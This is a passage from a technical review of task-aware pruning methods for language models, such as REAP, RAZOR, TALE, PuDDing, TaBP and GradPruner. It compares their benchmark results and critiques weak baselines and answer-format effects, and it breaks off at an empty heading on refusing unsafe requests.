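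The best criterion differed between the models, so a user has to test the criteria on the particular model. On Gemma, pruning with REAP lowered the HumanEval+ score from 92.7% to 76.2%. Routing mass, which adds up the weights the router gives each expert, lowered it only to 89.0%. But when Jha kept only a quarter of Qwen's experts, routing mass left a model that could not complete the coding tests, whereas the model pruned with REAP scored 78.7%.

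Even perplexity on code could not replace testing the generated programs. Deleting a random half of Qwen's experts improved perplexity on unseen code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the model then solved only 31.1% of the HumanEval+ problems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token after correct text, but a model writing a program has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

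Jha also tried to keep the experts most specific to code, by dividing each expert's contribution on code by its contribution on general text. With half the experts left, the model pruned this way solved only 20.1% of the problems. The ratio gives a low score to experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text, which are also important for code. This supports the decision by Tian and colleagues to protect shared channels, even if their method is crude.

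Calibrating on the model's own answers also helped here, raising the HumanEval+ score from 78.7% to 81.7% with a quarter of the experts left. For a user with enough memory, though, quantization was the safer choice. The full Qwen model stored at about three bits per weight took up 17.1 gigabytes and scored 77.5% on MBPP+, while the half-pruned model at eight bits took up 19.75 gigabytes and scored 72.8%. Deleting experts did not speed up generation either, because each token still passes through the same number of them.

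### Whether the other experts can compensate

REAP measures the size of an expert's contribution, but deleting a large contribution does little harm if the remaining experts produce nearly the same output. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are single numbers. After one expert is deleted, the layer averages the outputs of the other two.

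| Outputs | Original average | Change after deleting the first | Change after deleting the second | Change after deleting the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

Each expert's output is the same size in both rows, so pruning by size deletes the second expert each time. This is the worst choice in the first row and the best in the second.

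RAZOR instead calculates how the layer's output would change. When an expert disappears, the router sends the token to the next expert in its ranking and rescales the weights. Let $c$ be the original combined output, $w_i$ the weight of expert $i$, and $d_i = f_i - c$ the difference between its output and the combination. If expert $p$ takes the place of expert $i$, the change is

$$\delta_i = \frac{\|w_i d_i - w_p d_p\|_2}{1 - w_i + w_p}$$

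Expert $i$ is easy to replace if its output is close to the combination or if $p$ pulls the output in a similar direction. RAZOR takes the root mean square of this change over the tokens that expert $i$ processes and deletes the experts with the lowest values.

Song and Zheng calibrated on 2,048 examples from seven domains, including mathematics, code, instructions and tool use. They tested the pruned models on nine benchmarks that cover the same areas as well as long documents and graduate-level knowledge. The average scores were:

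| Model | Experts deleted | Unpruned | Frequency | REAP | RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 25% | 44.8 | 40.4 | 42.4 | 44.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50% | 44.8 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 25% | 61.6 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 50% | 61.6 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

RAZOR beat REAP on every benchmark in all four settings. When RAZOR deleted half of Qwen's experts, the model's coding average fell only from 60.1 to 59.1, but its score on graduate-level knowledge fell from 62.8 to 49.2. On a set of programming problems, 25.8% of the pruned model's responses reached the length limit before finishing, compared with 16.0% for the original and 24.2% for the REAP version.

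A more exact calculation did not reliably give a better model. Accounting for the rescaled weights but not the replacement expert brought GLM's predictions slightly closer to the original model's, but moved Qwen's further away, raising its KL divergence by 7% to 12%. The formula is exact for removing one expert from one layer. In practice, pruning removes half the experts at once, possibly including the expected replacement, and this changes the inputs to every later layer.

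## Scoring layers by performance on the target task

Computing a layer's score on task examples is not enough to measure performance on the task, because perplexity on mathematics problems still depends mostly on how well the model predicts ordinary words. Several methods therefore score layers by whether the model answers correctly, or by a closely related measure.

Pruning for a target task predates today's large language models. Movement pruning, which Sanh, Wolf and Rush introduced in 2020, fine-tunes a model on the task and deletes the weights that training moves towards zero. Greedy layer pruning (Peer and colleagues, 2022) removes one layer at a time, according to task performance. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out that greedy layer pruning fixes the number of layers in advance and retrains the pruned model on the task, whereas their own method does neither.

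### Accuracy as the criterion

Hinostroza and colleagues delete a layer and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Let $A$ be the full model's accuracy on the calibration questions, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ the expected accuracy from guessing. The layer's score is

$$s_\ell = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)}$$

A layer scores 0 if deleting it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and 1 if deleting it reduces accuracy to chance. The score is negative if the deletion improves accuracy. For example, suppose a model gets 65% on a four-option test and 45% without a certain layer. It has lost 20 of its 40 points above chance, so the layer scores 0.5.

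The correction for guessing makes scores comparable between tasks. It hardly affects which layers a pruner deletes for a single task, because a higher $A_{-\ell}$ gives a lower score with or without the correction.

Hinostroza and colleagues score multiple-choice tests in the usual way, by comparing the probabilities of the options. For collections of text such as C4 and the mathematics set MathInstruct, they check only whether the model predicts the last token of each text. The model sees the rest of a worked solution before it predicts that token, so predicting it is much easier than solving the problem.

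In the main test, a quarter of Llama 3 8B was deleted without retraining the model. For each benchmark, every criterion was calibrated on that benchmark's training set, and the layers were rescored after each deletion. OpenBookQA, one of the eight benchmarks, consists of elementary science questions.

| Benchmark | Unpruned | Pruned by accuracy | Pruned by cosine similarity | Pruned by perplexity |
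|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 53.2% | 49.6% | 45.7% | 38.1% |
| ARC Easy | 81.0% | 75.0% | 67.8% | 53.1% |
| BoolQ | 82.0% | 84.0% | 66.3% | 62.1% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.8% | 44.0% | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| PIQA | 81.3% | 79.1% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| Winogrande | 73.6% | 73.8% | 71.4% | 62.1% |
| MMLU | 65.1% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Average | 70.0% | 67.5% | 59.5% | 54.9% |

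Pruning by accuracy lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, while SliceGPT, the best of the other methods, lowered them by 8.2. Mistral 7B averaged 70.2% unpruned, 67.0% when pruned by accuracy, 58.0% when pruned by cosine similarity and 57.3% when pruned by perplexity.

The perplexity results show that using data from the target task is not enough if the objective stays the same. Task data did improve pruning by perplexity, which scored only 47.1% when all eight benchmarks shared one mixture of calibration data. About half of that improvement came from MMLU. But with the same task data and deletion procedure, pruning by perplexity still scored 12.6 points lower than pruning by accuracy.

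Much of the advantage of pruning by accuracy depends on rescoring the remaining layers after each deletion, as greedy deletion does. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead scored the layers once and deleted the lowest-scoring ones together, the pruned models averaged 60.6% accuracy with accuracy-based scoring and 59.9% with cosine similarity. On BoolQ, pruning by accuracy gave 52.2% with this one-shot deletion and 84.0% with greedy deletion.

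Rescoring also makes the method slow. Removing eight of 32 layers takes eight runs through the data with cosine similarity and 228 with accuracy, which is why the times were about 9 minutes and 4.6 hours. The 4.6 hours is an average over four datasets, which ranged from 1.1 hours for short programming tasks to 7.7 hours for C4. For Llama 3 70B, Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half the model would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two Nvidia H100s. They also found that the scores changed little beyond about 500 calibration examples, so a user can save time by keeping the set small.

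### TALE

Hinostroza and colleagues decide in advance how much to delete. TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), the method of Naim and colleagues, also uses accuracy to choose layers but lets it determine when to stop. Given a set of labelled selection questions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the complete model.
2. Make one candidate for each remaining layer by deleting that layer.
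3. Measure each candidate's accuracy on the selection questions.
4. Take the candidate with the highest accuracy.
5. If its accuracy is at or above a threshold, make it the current model and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The paper defines the threshold in two ways. In the pseudocode, the best candidate has to satisfy

$$A_{\text{best}} \ge A_{\text{current}} - \varepsilon$$

so accuracy could fall by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. The text instead describes a fixed floor, 8% below the accuracy of the original model, which prevents a gradual slide. The search continues a little below the original accuracy in case a later deletion brings a large improvement.

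The user then picks a model from the sequence, such as the most accurate one or the fastest one that still matches the original's accuracy.

The selection questions come from the training data, and the reported accuracy is measured on separate questions. This matters because TALE repeatedly picks the best of about 30 candidates, which inflates accuracy on the selection questions. With 500 to 1,500 selection questions per task, the choice of layers was fairly stable. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC Easy, 500 and 1,000 questions led to the same five deletions, and using 200 changed only one of them. A search took one to two hours on an Nvidia A100 for most tasks and about three hours for mathematics, where the model has to write out solutions.

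Naim and colleagues also ran the search using other scores. When guided by cosine similarity, it deleted two layers of a Llama model, and accuracy on ARC Easy fell from 79.5% to 58.5%. That drop is surprisingly large, since Hinostroza and colleagues still got 67.8% on ARC Easy after using cosine similarity to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B. Differences in implementation may have contributed.

When guided by perplexity, the search removed about 10% of Llama 3.1 8B and raised its WikiText perplexity only from 24.6 to 24.9. The perplexity of Lucie 7B, an open model tuned for French conversation, improved from 46.1 to 36.4. Naim and colleagues say that pruning this way did not improve performance on downstream tasks, though they list no accuracies for these models.

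They report that when accuracy guided the pruning, the best pruned models beat the unpruned ones on all nine tasks. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained instructions and a question but no solved examples.

### Weak baselines and answer format

Some of the largest gains were in mathematics. Deleting only layer 3 raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 39% to 59% on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems that each involve more than five pieces of information. Few people would expect such an improvement from removing part of a trained model, so it is worth checking whether the unpruned model was performing normally.

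The few-shot results help with this. In these tests, the prompt also contained five or eight solved examples.

| Model and test | Zero-shot, unpruned | Zero-shot, TALE | Few-shot, unpruned | Few-shot, TALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | 39.0% | 59.0% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 25.4% | 28.2% | 44.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 48.8% | 53.8% | 59.2% | 62.4% |
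| Lucie 7B, GSM8K-Hard | 32.0% | 39.0% | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| Lucie 7B, MMLU | 13.0% | 54.0% | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Lucie 7B, BoolQ | 53.0% | 74.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

On GSM8K-Hard, adding examples to the prompt helped the unpruned Llama model slightly more than deleting the layer did. With the examples in the prompt, TALE found no layer worth deleting. Examples show a model how to set out its answer and when to stop, so correcting the form of the answers may account for much of the 20-point gain.

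The test rules make this plausible. The model had to put its final number after a marker at the end of the solution, and it could write at most 200 tokens. A correct solution that hit the limit before giving the number would count as wrong. If deleting layer 3 made the model's solutions shorter, its score would rise even if its arithmetic did not improve. Counting unfinished solutions before and after the deletion would test this. Another table in the paper gives the same unpruned model 15.1% on GSM8K-Hard, so the baseline also varied a great deal.

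Answer format probably lowered some of the other baselines too. Lucie scored 13% on MMLU, about half of what guessing would give, so it must often have failed to give a valid letter. Llama 2 7B scored 41.2% on Winogrande, where guessing would give 50%, and 56% after pruning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.8% on Winogrande when it had to write its answer, but 75.9% when the software compared the options' probabilities. TALE could delete 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's layers without lowering the written score, but this shows little because that score was already close to guessing.

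However, answer format cannot explain all the gains. TALE still raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 3 to 5 points on four tests in which the software compared answer probabilities and the model wrote nothing. On BoolQ, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 87.6%. Fine-tuning should also teach a model the expected format, yet the fine-tuned Llama model scored 42.7% on the mathematics problems without TALE, 50.9% when Naim and colleagues applied TALE after fine-tuning, and 54.0% when they applied it before.

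Even these scores are low for this model. Shrestha and colleagues measured 79.3% for the unpruned Llama 3.1 8B on the full GSM8K test, although its problems are easier on average. Some of the test sets also seem to have been very small. The few-shot percentages for GSM8K-Hard fit a set of 89 problems (60.67% is 54 out of 89). If so, Lucie's few-shot gain is two problems. TALE probably produces modest real gains on some tasks, but there is little evidence that it makes a well-prompted model much better at mathematics.

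### The likelihood of the right answer

Accuracy is a coarse signal because it changes only when an answer flips. Suppose the model still gives every right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones when layer A is removed, but only a slightly higher probability when layer B is removed. The two layers get the same accuracy score, but after losing layer B the model may fail at the next deletion. Accuracy is also noisy. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points, which can hide small differences between layers.

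Wee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, score layers by the probability of the right answer instead. If the first $S$ tokens of an example are the question and tokens $S+1$ to $T$ are the answer, their task likelihood loss is

$$\mathrm{tl} = -\frac{1}{T-S}\sum_{t=S+1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This is the average loss from the perplexity formula, computed over only the answer's tokens. If a question has 60 tokens and its answer has two, the answer makes up about 3% of the tokens in the ordinary average but all of them in this one.

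When the possible answers are known, Wee and colleagues also use the margin between a right answer and a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{tld} = \mathrm{tl}(\text{question, right answer}) - \mathrm{tl}(\text{question, wrong answer})$$

The margin is negative when the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so lower is better. Unlike perplexity on the right answers, it increases when a deletion makes the wrong answer more likely.

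On Winogrande, Wee and colleagues first calculated the loss over whole sentences. When they rewrote the sentences as questions and calculated the loss on the answer alone, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.2%.

One experiment in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* separates the effect of the data from the effect of the objective. It deleted seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B and averaged accuracy over six commonsense and science benchmarks.

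| Objective | Calibration data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | WikiText | 57.2% |
| Perplexity | Data from each task | 59.3% |
| Task likelihood | Data from each task | 61.0% |

Changing the data gained 2.1 points, and changing the objective gained another 1.7. The second gain may be smaller, because the figure is 60.1% in the text but 61.0% in the table. Even 1.7 points is far below the 12.6-point difference between perplexity and accuracy on Llama 3 8B, and Kim and colleagues found that a similar margin had no consistent advantage over perplexity.

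### Choosing layers for each prompt

Wee and colleagues' full method, PuDDing, does not require the task to be specified in advance. It first runs greedy deletion on five tasks with each of the two new losses, which gives ten sets of layers to remove. A router, which is a version of the language model BERT with about 110 million weights, then uses each prompt to predict the loss for every set and picks the set with the lowest prediction. The device loads only the remaining layers into its fast memory, so the complete model has to stay in storage.

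Llama 3.1 8B ran about 1.2 times as fast with seven layers removed, and routing took 4 to 8 milliseconds per prompt. Average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 57.2% for SLEB, which prunes by perplexity, and 74.9% for the unpruned model. The router added less than a point to the 61.0% that fixed sets had reached for known tasks. When Wee and colleagues ran SLEB separately on each prompt, accuracy fell to 52.6%, probably because one prompt contains too little information.

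Nearly half of PuDDing's lead over SLEB comes from BoolQ, where PuDDing scored 62.0% and SLEB scored 49.1%. Always answering yes would score 62.2%, so the higher score is weak evidence that PuDDing preserved the ability to answer the questions.

The same problem affects the example that Wee and colleagues use to motivate the method. When they deleted layer 29 instead of layer 30, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 62.2% to 38.0%, while accuracy on PIQA and Winogrande rose slightly. They suggest that layer 29 may contain more of the knowledge BoolQ requires. But a model that always answers no scores 37.8%, so the pruned model may simply have switched from answering yes to answering no.

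The router's choices are better evidence that tasks depend on different layers. The router removed layers 20, 26 and 27 for over 80% of the prompts in every task. It removed layer 4 for over 80% of ARC prompts but under 40% of PIQA and Winogrande prompts.

PuDDing also did better than SLEB on tasks outside the router's training data, though both scored far below the unpruned model. On MMLU, the unpruned model scored 63.5%, PuDDing 39.0% and SLEB 23.8%, which is no better than guessing. On MathQA, they scored 39.5%, 27.2% and 25.2% respectively.

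### Confidence instead of correctness

Scoring layers by accuracy or task likelihood requires correct answers and many runs of the model. *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, TaBP, that can work without either.

A transformer converts its final vector into token probabilities with an output matrix. TaBP applies a copy of this matrix after every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The calibration data consists of multiple-choice questions, and TaBP considers only the option letters. It measures the uncertainty of each early prediction by its entropy:

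$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\log p_\ell(v)$$

Here $p_\ell(v)$ is the probability of option $v$ after layer $\ell$. Entropy is 0 when one option has probability 1, and 1.39 when four options are equally likely. If a layer changes the probabilities from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.94.

For Llama 3 8B, Jo and colleagues scored each layer by the share of questions on which it lowered the entropy. TaBP deletes the lowest-scoring layers, but never any from the first half of the model. Scoring took 72 seconds on an A100, compared with 227.5 seconds for SLEB.

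The weakness of this score is that confidence is not correctness. A layer that makes the model more certain of a wrong answer counts as useful. The results with a quarter of the layers removed were mixed (COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event):

| Benchmark | Unpruned | TaBP | SLEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 80.1% | 53.8% | 61.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 53.3% | 40.6% | 31.7% |
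| BoolQ | 81.4% | 64.3% | 42.1% |
| COPA | 89.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| Winogrande | 72.9% | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| Average | 76.5% | 60.9% | 56.6% |

Jo and colleagues calibrated TaBP on 1,024 training questions from ARC Easy, yet it scored eight points lower on ARC Easy than SLEB, which used perplexity. TaBP's average score was higher mainly because of BoolQ, where it again scored close to what always answering yes would get. Without BoolQ, its average lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4.

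Jo and colleagues also found that calibrating on HellaSwag led to a lower HellaSwag score (54.3%) than calibrating on ARC Easy (59.4%) or Winogrande (61.2%). They take this as a sign that TaBP does not depend much on the calibration data. It also gives users little reason to expect better results on a task from calibrating on that task than from calibrating on a different one.

Labels did not help TaBP either. Jo and colleagues tried six other measures in place of entropy, including the probability of the correct option. In one set-up, using that probability gave an average of 63.9%, the same as using the probability of the option the model rated most likely, which needs no labels. The advantage of pruning by accuracy may therefore come less from the labels than from deleting each layer and running the rest of the model, because an early prediction cannot show how later layers will respond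 to the deletion.

TaBP's average looks slightly better than it should because Jo and colleagues chose entropy as the measure after comparing results on the same benchmarks. The variants they tried scored from 55.4% to 63.9%.

### Gradients from the start of fine-tuning

Someone who plans to fine-tune the model for the task anyway can use the first training steps to score its layers. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *GradPruner*, observed that the loss falls steeply during the first 1% of steps and used the gradients from those steps to score the layers.

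They train with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns two small matrices whose product is added to it. At each step, they multiply the gradients of the small matrices to get a matrix $G$ of the same shape as $W$. This is a stand-in for the gradient of $W$, not the exact value. Over $t$ steps, a layer's score is

$$s_\ell = \sum_{k}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} G_{i,k}^2$$

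where $k$ runs over all the weights in the layer's matrices. Huang and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest scores and then fine-tune the pruned model. Accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted more than about 30% of the layers. They could remove three more by adding some of the deleted weights to the nearest surviving layer before them, but only where the two weights had the same sign.

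A large gradient shows that a small change to a weight would affect the task loss, but it doesn't measure the damage from deleting the whole layer. A layer that already does its part of the task well may have small gradients and still be essential, for the same reason that gradients vanish at a minimum in Optimal Brain Damage.

Even so, the results after fine-tuning were good. The table shows averages on eight medical, financial and general datasets after pruning 40% of Llama 3.1 8B. The medical and financial scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, so the averages don't measure accuracy alone.

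| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| GradPruner | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Best other pruning method | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, not pruned further | 77.7 | 77.4 |

Pruning cut the fine-tuning time by about a third and the running time by almost 40%. But a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model that anyone can download, scored within 0.5 to 1.2 points of GradPruner. For these tasks, a user might reasonably skip the pruning.

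### Neurons that respond to the task

Scores for the target task can also apply to smaller units than layers. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for feed-forward neurons that respond more strongly to one task than to others. They used Qwen 2.5 models already specialised for mathematics or code, and defined a neuron's selectivity as

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

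Here $\mu_{\text{task}}$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ are the neuron's average absolute activations on the task prompts and the other prompts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all the prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The other prompts came from everyday dialogue and questions about supplied passages. Scoring needs 800 prompts from each dataset but does not need their answers.

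Siam and colleagues deleted the neurons with the lowest selectivity, taking the same share from every layer. They tested the mathematics models on GSM8K and the code models on HumanEval.

| Neurons deleted | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
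| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| 35%, then fine-tuned | 73.8% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 31.1% |

This consistently worked better than deleting neurons at random. When Siam and colleagues instead deleted the 10% of neurons with the highest selectivity, performance collapsed completely. The collapse shows that the task needs those neurons, but other tasks may need them too.

Selectivity, like the ratio Jha tried for experts, gives a low score to neurons that are active on every kind of text, even if the task depends on them. Once the pruner has removed the neurons that mainly serve other tasks, it starts to delete these shared ones. This may be one reason accuracy falls faster beyond 15% to 20%.

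The pruned models also had a serious problem that accuracy did not measure. With 30% of its neurons deleted, the 7B mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in repetition or failed to stop. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Fine-tuning reduced the share of outputs that repeated or failed to stop to 22.8%.

### The methods compared

The results in this table come from different models, tests and pruning ratios, so they do not rank the methods against each other.

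| Method | Signal | Labels needed | Cost of scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | Accuracy lost when a layer is deleted | Yes | 4.6 hours on average for a quarter of Llama 3 8B | 67.5%, against 59.5% for cosine similarity and 70.0% unpruned |
| TALE | Accuracy after each deletion, with a stopping rule | Yes | 1 to 3 hours per task | GSM8K-Hard from 39% to 59% zero-shot, but no gain with solved examples |
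| PuDDing | Likelihood of the answer, with a router | Yes | Ten greedy searches and training the router | 61.9%, against 57.2% for SLEB and 74.9% unpruned |
| TaBP | Change in the entropy of early predictions | No | 72 seconds | 60.9%, against 56.6% for SLEB, but worse on ARC Easy |
| GradPruner | Squared gradients early in fine-tuning | Yes | The first 1% of fine-tuning | 78.2 after fine-tuning, against 78.4 unpruned and 77.7 for a 3B model |
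| Task-specific neurons | Activation on the task compared with other text | No | One run through 800 prompts per dataset | 85.7% on GSM8K with 20% of neurons deleted, against 94.5% unpruned |

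## What pruning for one task costs elsewhere

Accuracy on the target task is a better proxy than perplexity for what the user wants, but it is still imperfect. The calibration questions are only a sample of the inputs the pruned model will receive, and the score measures only whether the answers are right. A layer can therefore look expendable even if it matters for other inputs or for behaviour that the questions don't test.

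A pruned model's measured accuracy also depends on the format of the questions. *The Benchmark Illusion* compares pruned models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions with their accuracy when they have to write the answer, in nine languages. Replacing English calibration text with a balanced multilingual mixture raised both scores but left the gap between them at about 44 points, which the multiple-choice score alone would not have revealed.

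### One pruned model for eight tasks

In their main experiment, Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B separately for each benchmark. They also pruned the model once, again by a quarter, and tested that version on all eight benchmarks. Pruning by accuracy gave an average of 65.0% when the calibration data mixed questions from all eight training sets, 63.2% with questions from ARC Easy alone, and 50.2% with C4. The unpruned model averaged 70.0%.

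Cosine similarity averaged 60.1% with the mixture and 59.7% with C4. Of the seven criteria compared, it had the highest average with C4, and accuracy had the lowest. Accuracy on C4 measures only last-token prediction, which has little to do with answering questions.

When nobody knows what the model will be used for, the best argument for a general criterion is that the cosine score depends so little on the text that unrepresentative calibration data can hardly distort it. The mixture did five points better, but it contained training questions from every benchmark in the test. Testing on a benchmark left out of the mixture would show more about unknown uses.

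The results for single calibration tasks come closer to such a test. The table shows how each pruned model did on its own calibration task and on the other seven, with averages calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the average on the same seven tasks for the model pruned by cosine similarity on C4.

| Calibration task | Accuracy on that task | Average on the other seven | Cosine similarity, same seven |
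|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 49.6% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| ARC Easy | 75.0% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| BoolQ | 84.1% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| HellaSwag | 71.5% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 63.7% | 63.0% |
| PIQA | 79.1% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| Winogrande | 73.8% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| MMLU | 63.0% | 59.6% | 62.4% |
| Average | 67.5% | 59.3% | 59.7% |

Compared with pruning by cosine similarity, pruning for one task barely lowered scores on the other tasks, on average, and raised the score on the calibration task by about eight points. The risk is that the effect on the other tasks varies with the calibration task. Calibrating on PIQA lowered scores on the other tasks by almost five points.

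Some tasks transferred much better than others. The model calibrated on ARC Easy scored higher on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag than the models calibrated on those two benchmarks. Hinostroza and colleagues call a transfer good if the model keeps at least 90% of the performance it would have had if calibrated on the test task's own training data. By that standard, both ARC sets transferred to nearly everything except BoolQ and MMLU, and nearly every task except MMLU transferred to HellaSwag.

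No other task transferred well to BoolQ or MMLU. The best MMLU score using another task's data was 50.5%, from OpenBookQA, compared with 63.0% using MMLU's own data. The model calibrated on PIQA scored 27.8% on MMLU, barely above guessing, and 48.6% on BoolQ, worse than always answering yes. Its entire deficit against cosine similarity comes from these two benchmarks. Hinostroza and colleagues expected the MMLU result because MMLU needs broad knowledge, but are less sure about BoolQ and suggest that its yes-or-no format may be unusually sensitive to pruning.

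All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, so the average drop in performance may not be as small when a model has to write out mathematics or code. In the single-layer tests described earlier, one layer of OLMo mattered greatly for mathematics and hardly at all for code.

### Layers that help on familiar inputs and hurt on others

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) examined in *TAPIOCA* why TALE, which deletes layers for as long as task accuracy holds up, can make a model more accurate. They argue that the deleted layers are useful on the kind of data the model was trained for but harmful on other data.

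To control the training data completely, they trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch. Each prompt contains several points on a straight line $y = ax + b$, followed by a new $x$, and the model has to predict $y$. During training, $a$ and $b$ always lay between −1 and 1. When TALE selected layers using lines from the same range, it found none to delete. With $a$ and $b$ between −2 and 2, it did find layers to delete, and the mean squared errors were:

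| Model | Coefficients from −1 to 1 | Coefficients from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.000008 | 0.0405 |
| Pruned for the wider range | 0.0118 | 0.0344 |

Pruning reduced the error on the wider range by 15% but made the error on the original range about 1,500 times as large. Even after pruning, the error on the wider range was about 4,300 times the full model's error on familiar lines.

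Sharma and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in large models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems and applied TALE separately for each test. The labels below follow their results table, which differs from their text. In the text, MMLU mathematics is the familiar test for the 120B model and the full MMLU is the unfamiliar one.

| Mathematics model | Test | Before TALE | After TALE |
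|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH-500 (familiar) | 87.5% | No deletion helped |
| 8B | MMLU mathematics | 36.7% | 44.1% |
| 8B | BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| 120B | MATH-500 (familiar) | 94.0% | No deletion helped |
| 120B | MMLU mathematics | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| 120B | BoolQ | 93.0% | 94.0% |

Two models fine-tuned on code behaved similarly. Deletions lowered their scores on the coding data by 3 to 4 points but raised those on parts of MMLU by 2.4 to 8 points. The largest gain was on college computer science, which has only 100 questions, so it amounts to eight more correct answers.

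The 8B mathematics result is weaker evidence than it looks. The training data contained ten copies of every MATH-500 problem and training ran for three passes, so the model had seen each problem 30 times before the test. Its 87.5% therefore partly measures memory, and memorised solutions may be especially easy to disrupt. MMLU, the unfamiliar test, differs from the training data in answer format as well as subject. Fine-tuning taught the model to write out solutions, whereas MMLU requires choosing one of four options, and a score of 36.7% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. TALE may have corrected a problem with answer format.

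The pattern fits an earlier result, in which TALE's 20-point gain on GSM8K-Hard disappeared when the prompt contained solved examples. Those examples probably made the input more like the model's training data.

### The evidence for distortion

*TAPIOCA* proposes a geometric explanation, in which training adapts each layer to vectors with certain lengths and distances between them. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors with different lengths and distances, and some layers amplify the difference. Deleting those layers brings the vectors closer to the pattern that the remaining layers can use.

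To test this, Sharma and colleagues measured the distance between the last token's vector and those of earlier tokens. In the small model, lines with coefficients between 1 and 2 produced larger distances than familiar lines, and the gap grew through the middle layers. TALE's deletions reduced this gap. The researchers then trained a model on coefficients from 1 to 2 and tested it on the range from −1 to 1. This time the deletions increased the distances, again bringing them closer to those for familiar lines, so pruning does not simply shrink the vectors. In the 8B mathematics model, distances on MMLU rose above those on MATH-500 after layer 14, and deleting five layers brought the two closer together.

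They also measured a layer's gain, which is the length of the vector leaving it divided by the length of the vector entering it. Layer 3 of the 8B model had a median gain of 1.22 on MMLU's mathematics questions and 8.49 on its religion questions, so the same weights can act very differently on different inputs. But TALE did not delete layer 3, so the clearest example of amplification is not a layer whose removal helped. Layer 25, which TALE did delete, had a median gain of only 1.09 on the religion questions.

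Two experiments intervene on the layers directly. One of them multiplies a layer's update by a factor $\alpha$:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 for one of the layers that TALE selects raised MMLU accuracy from 36.7% to 38.9%, with one small dip along the way. This suggests that the size of the update matters, not just whether the layer is present.

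In the other experiment, Sharma and colleagues kept layer 23 but inserted a matrix after it that approximately reversed its effect. Accuracy on high-school mathematics was 36.0% with the layer intact, 37.8% with the layer deleted and 37.5% with the reversal. They consider this causal evidence for the geometric explanation. However, the matrix reverses most of what the layer does, not only its effect on distances, so the experiment nearly repeats the deletion. The differences are also under two percentage points.

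The regression experiment shows that a layer can be worth deleting for one set of inputs and essential for another. Distorted distances may be the reason, but this is less certain. Either way, a user should take the questions used to choose which layers to delete from real requests, in the format the model will receive, and test again if the requests change.

### Refusing unsafe requests

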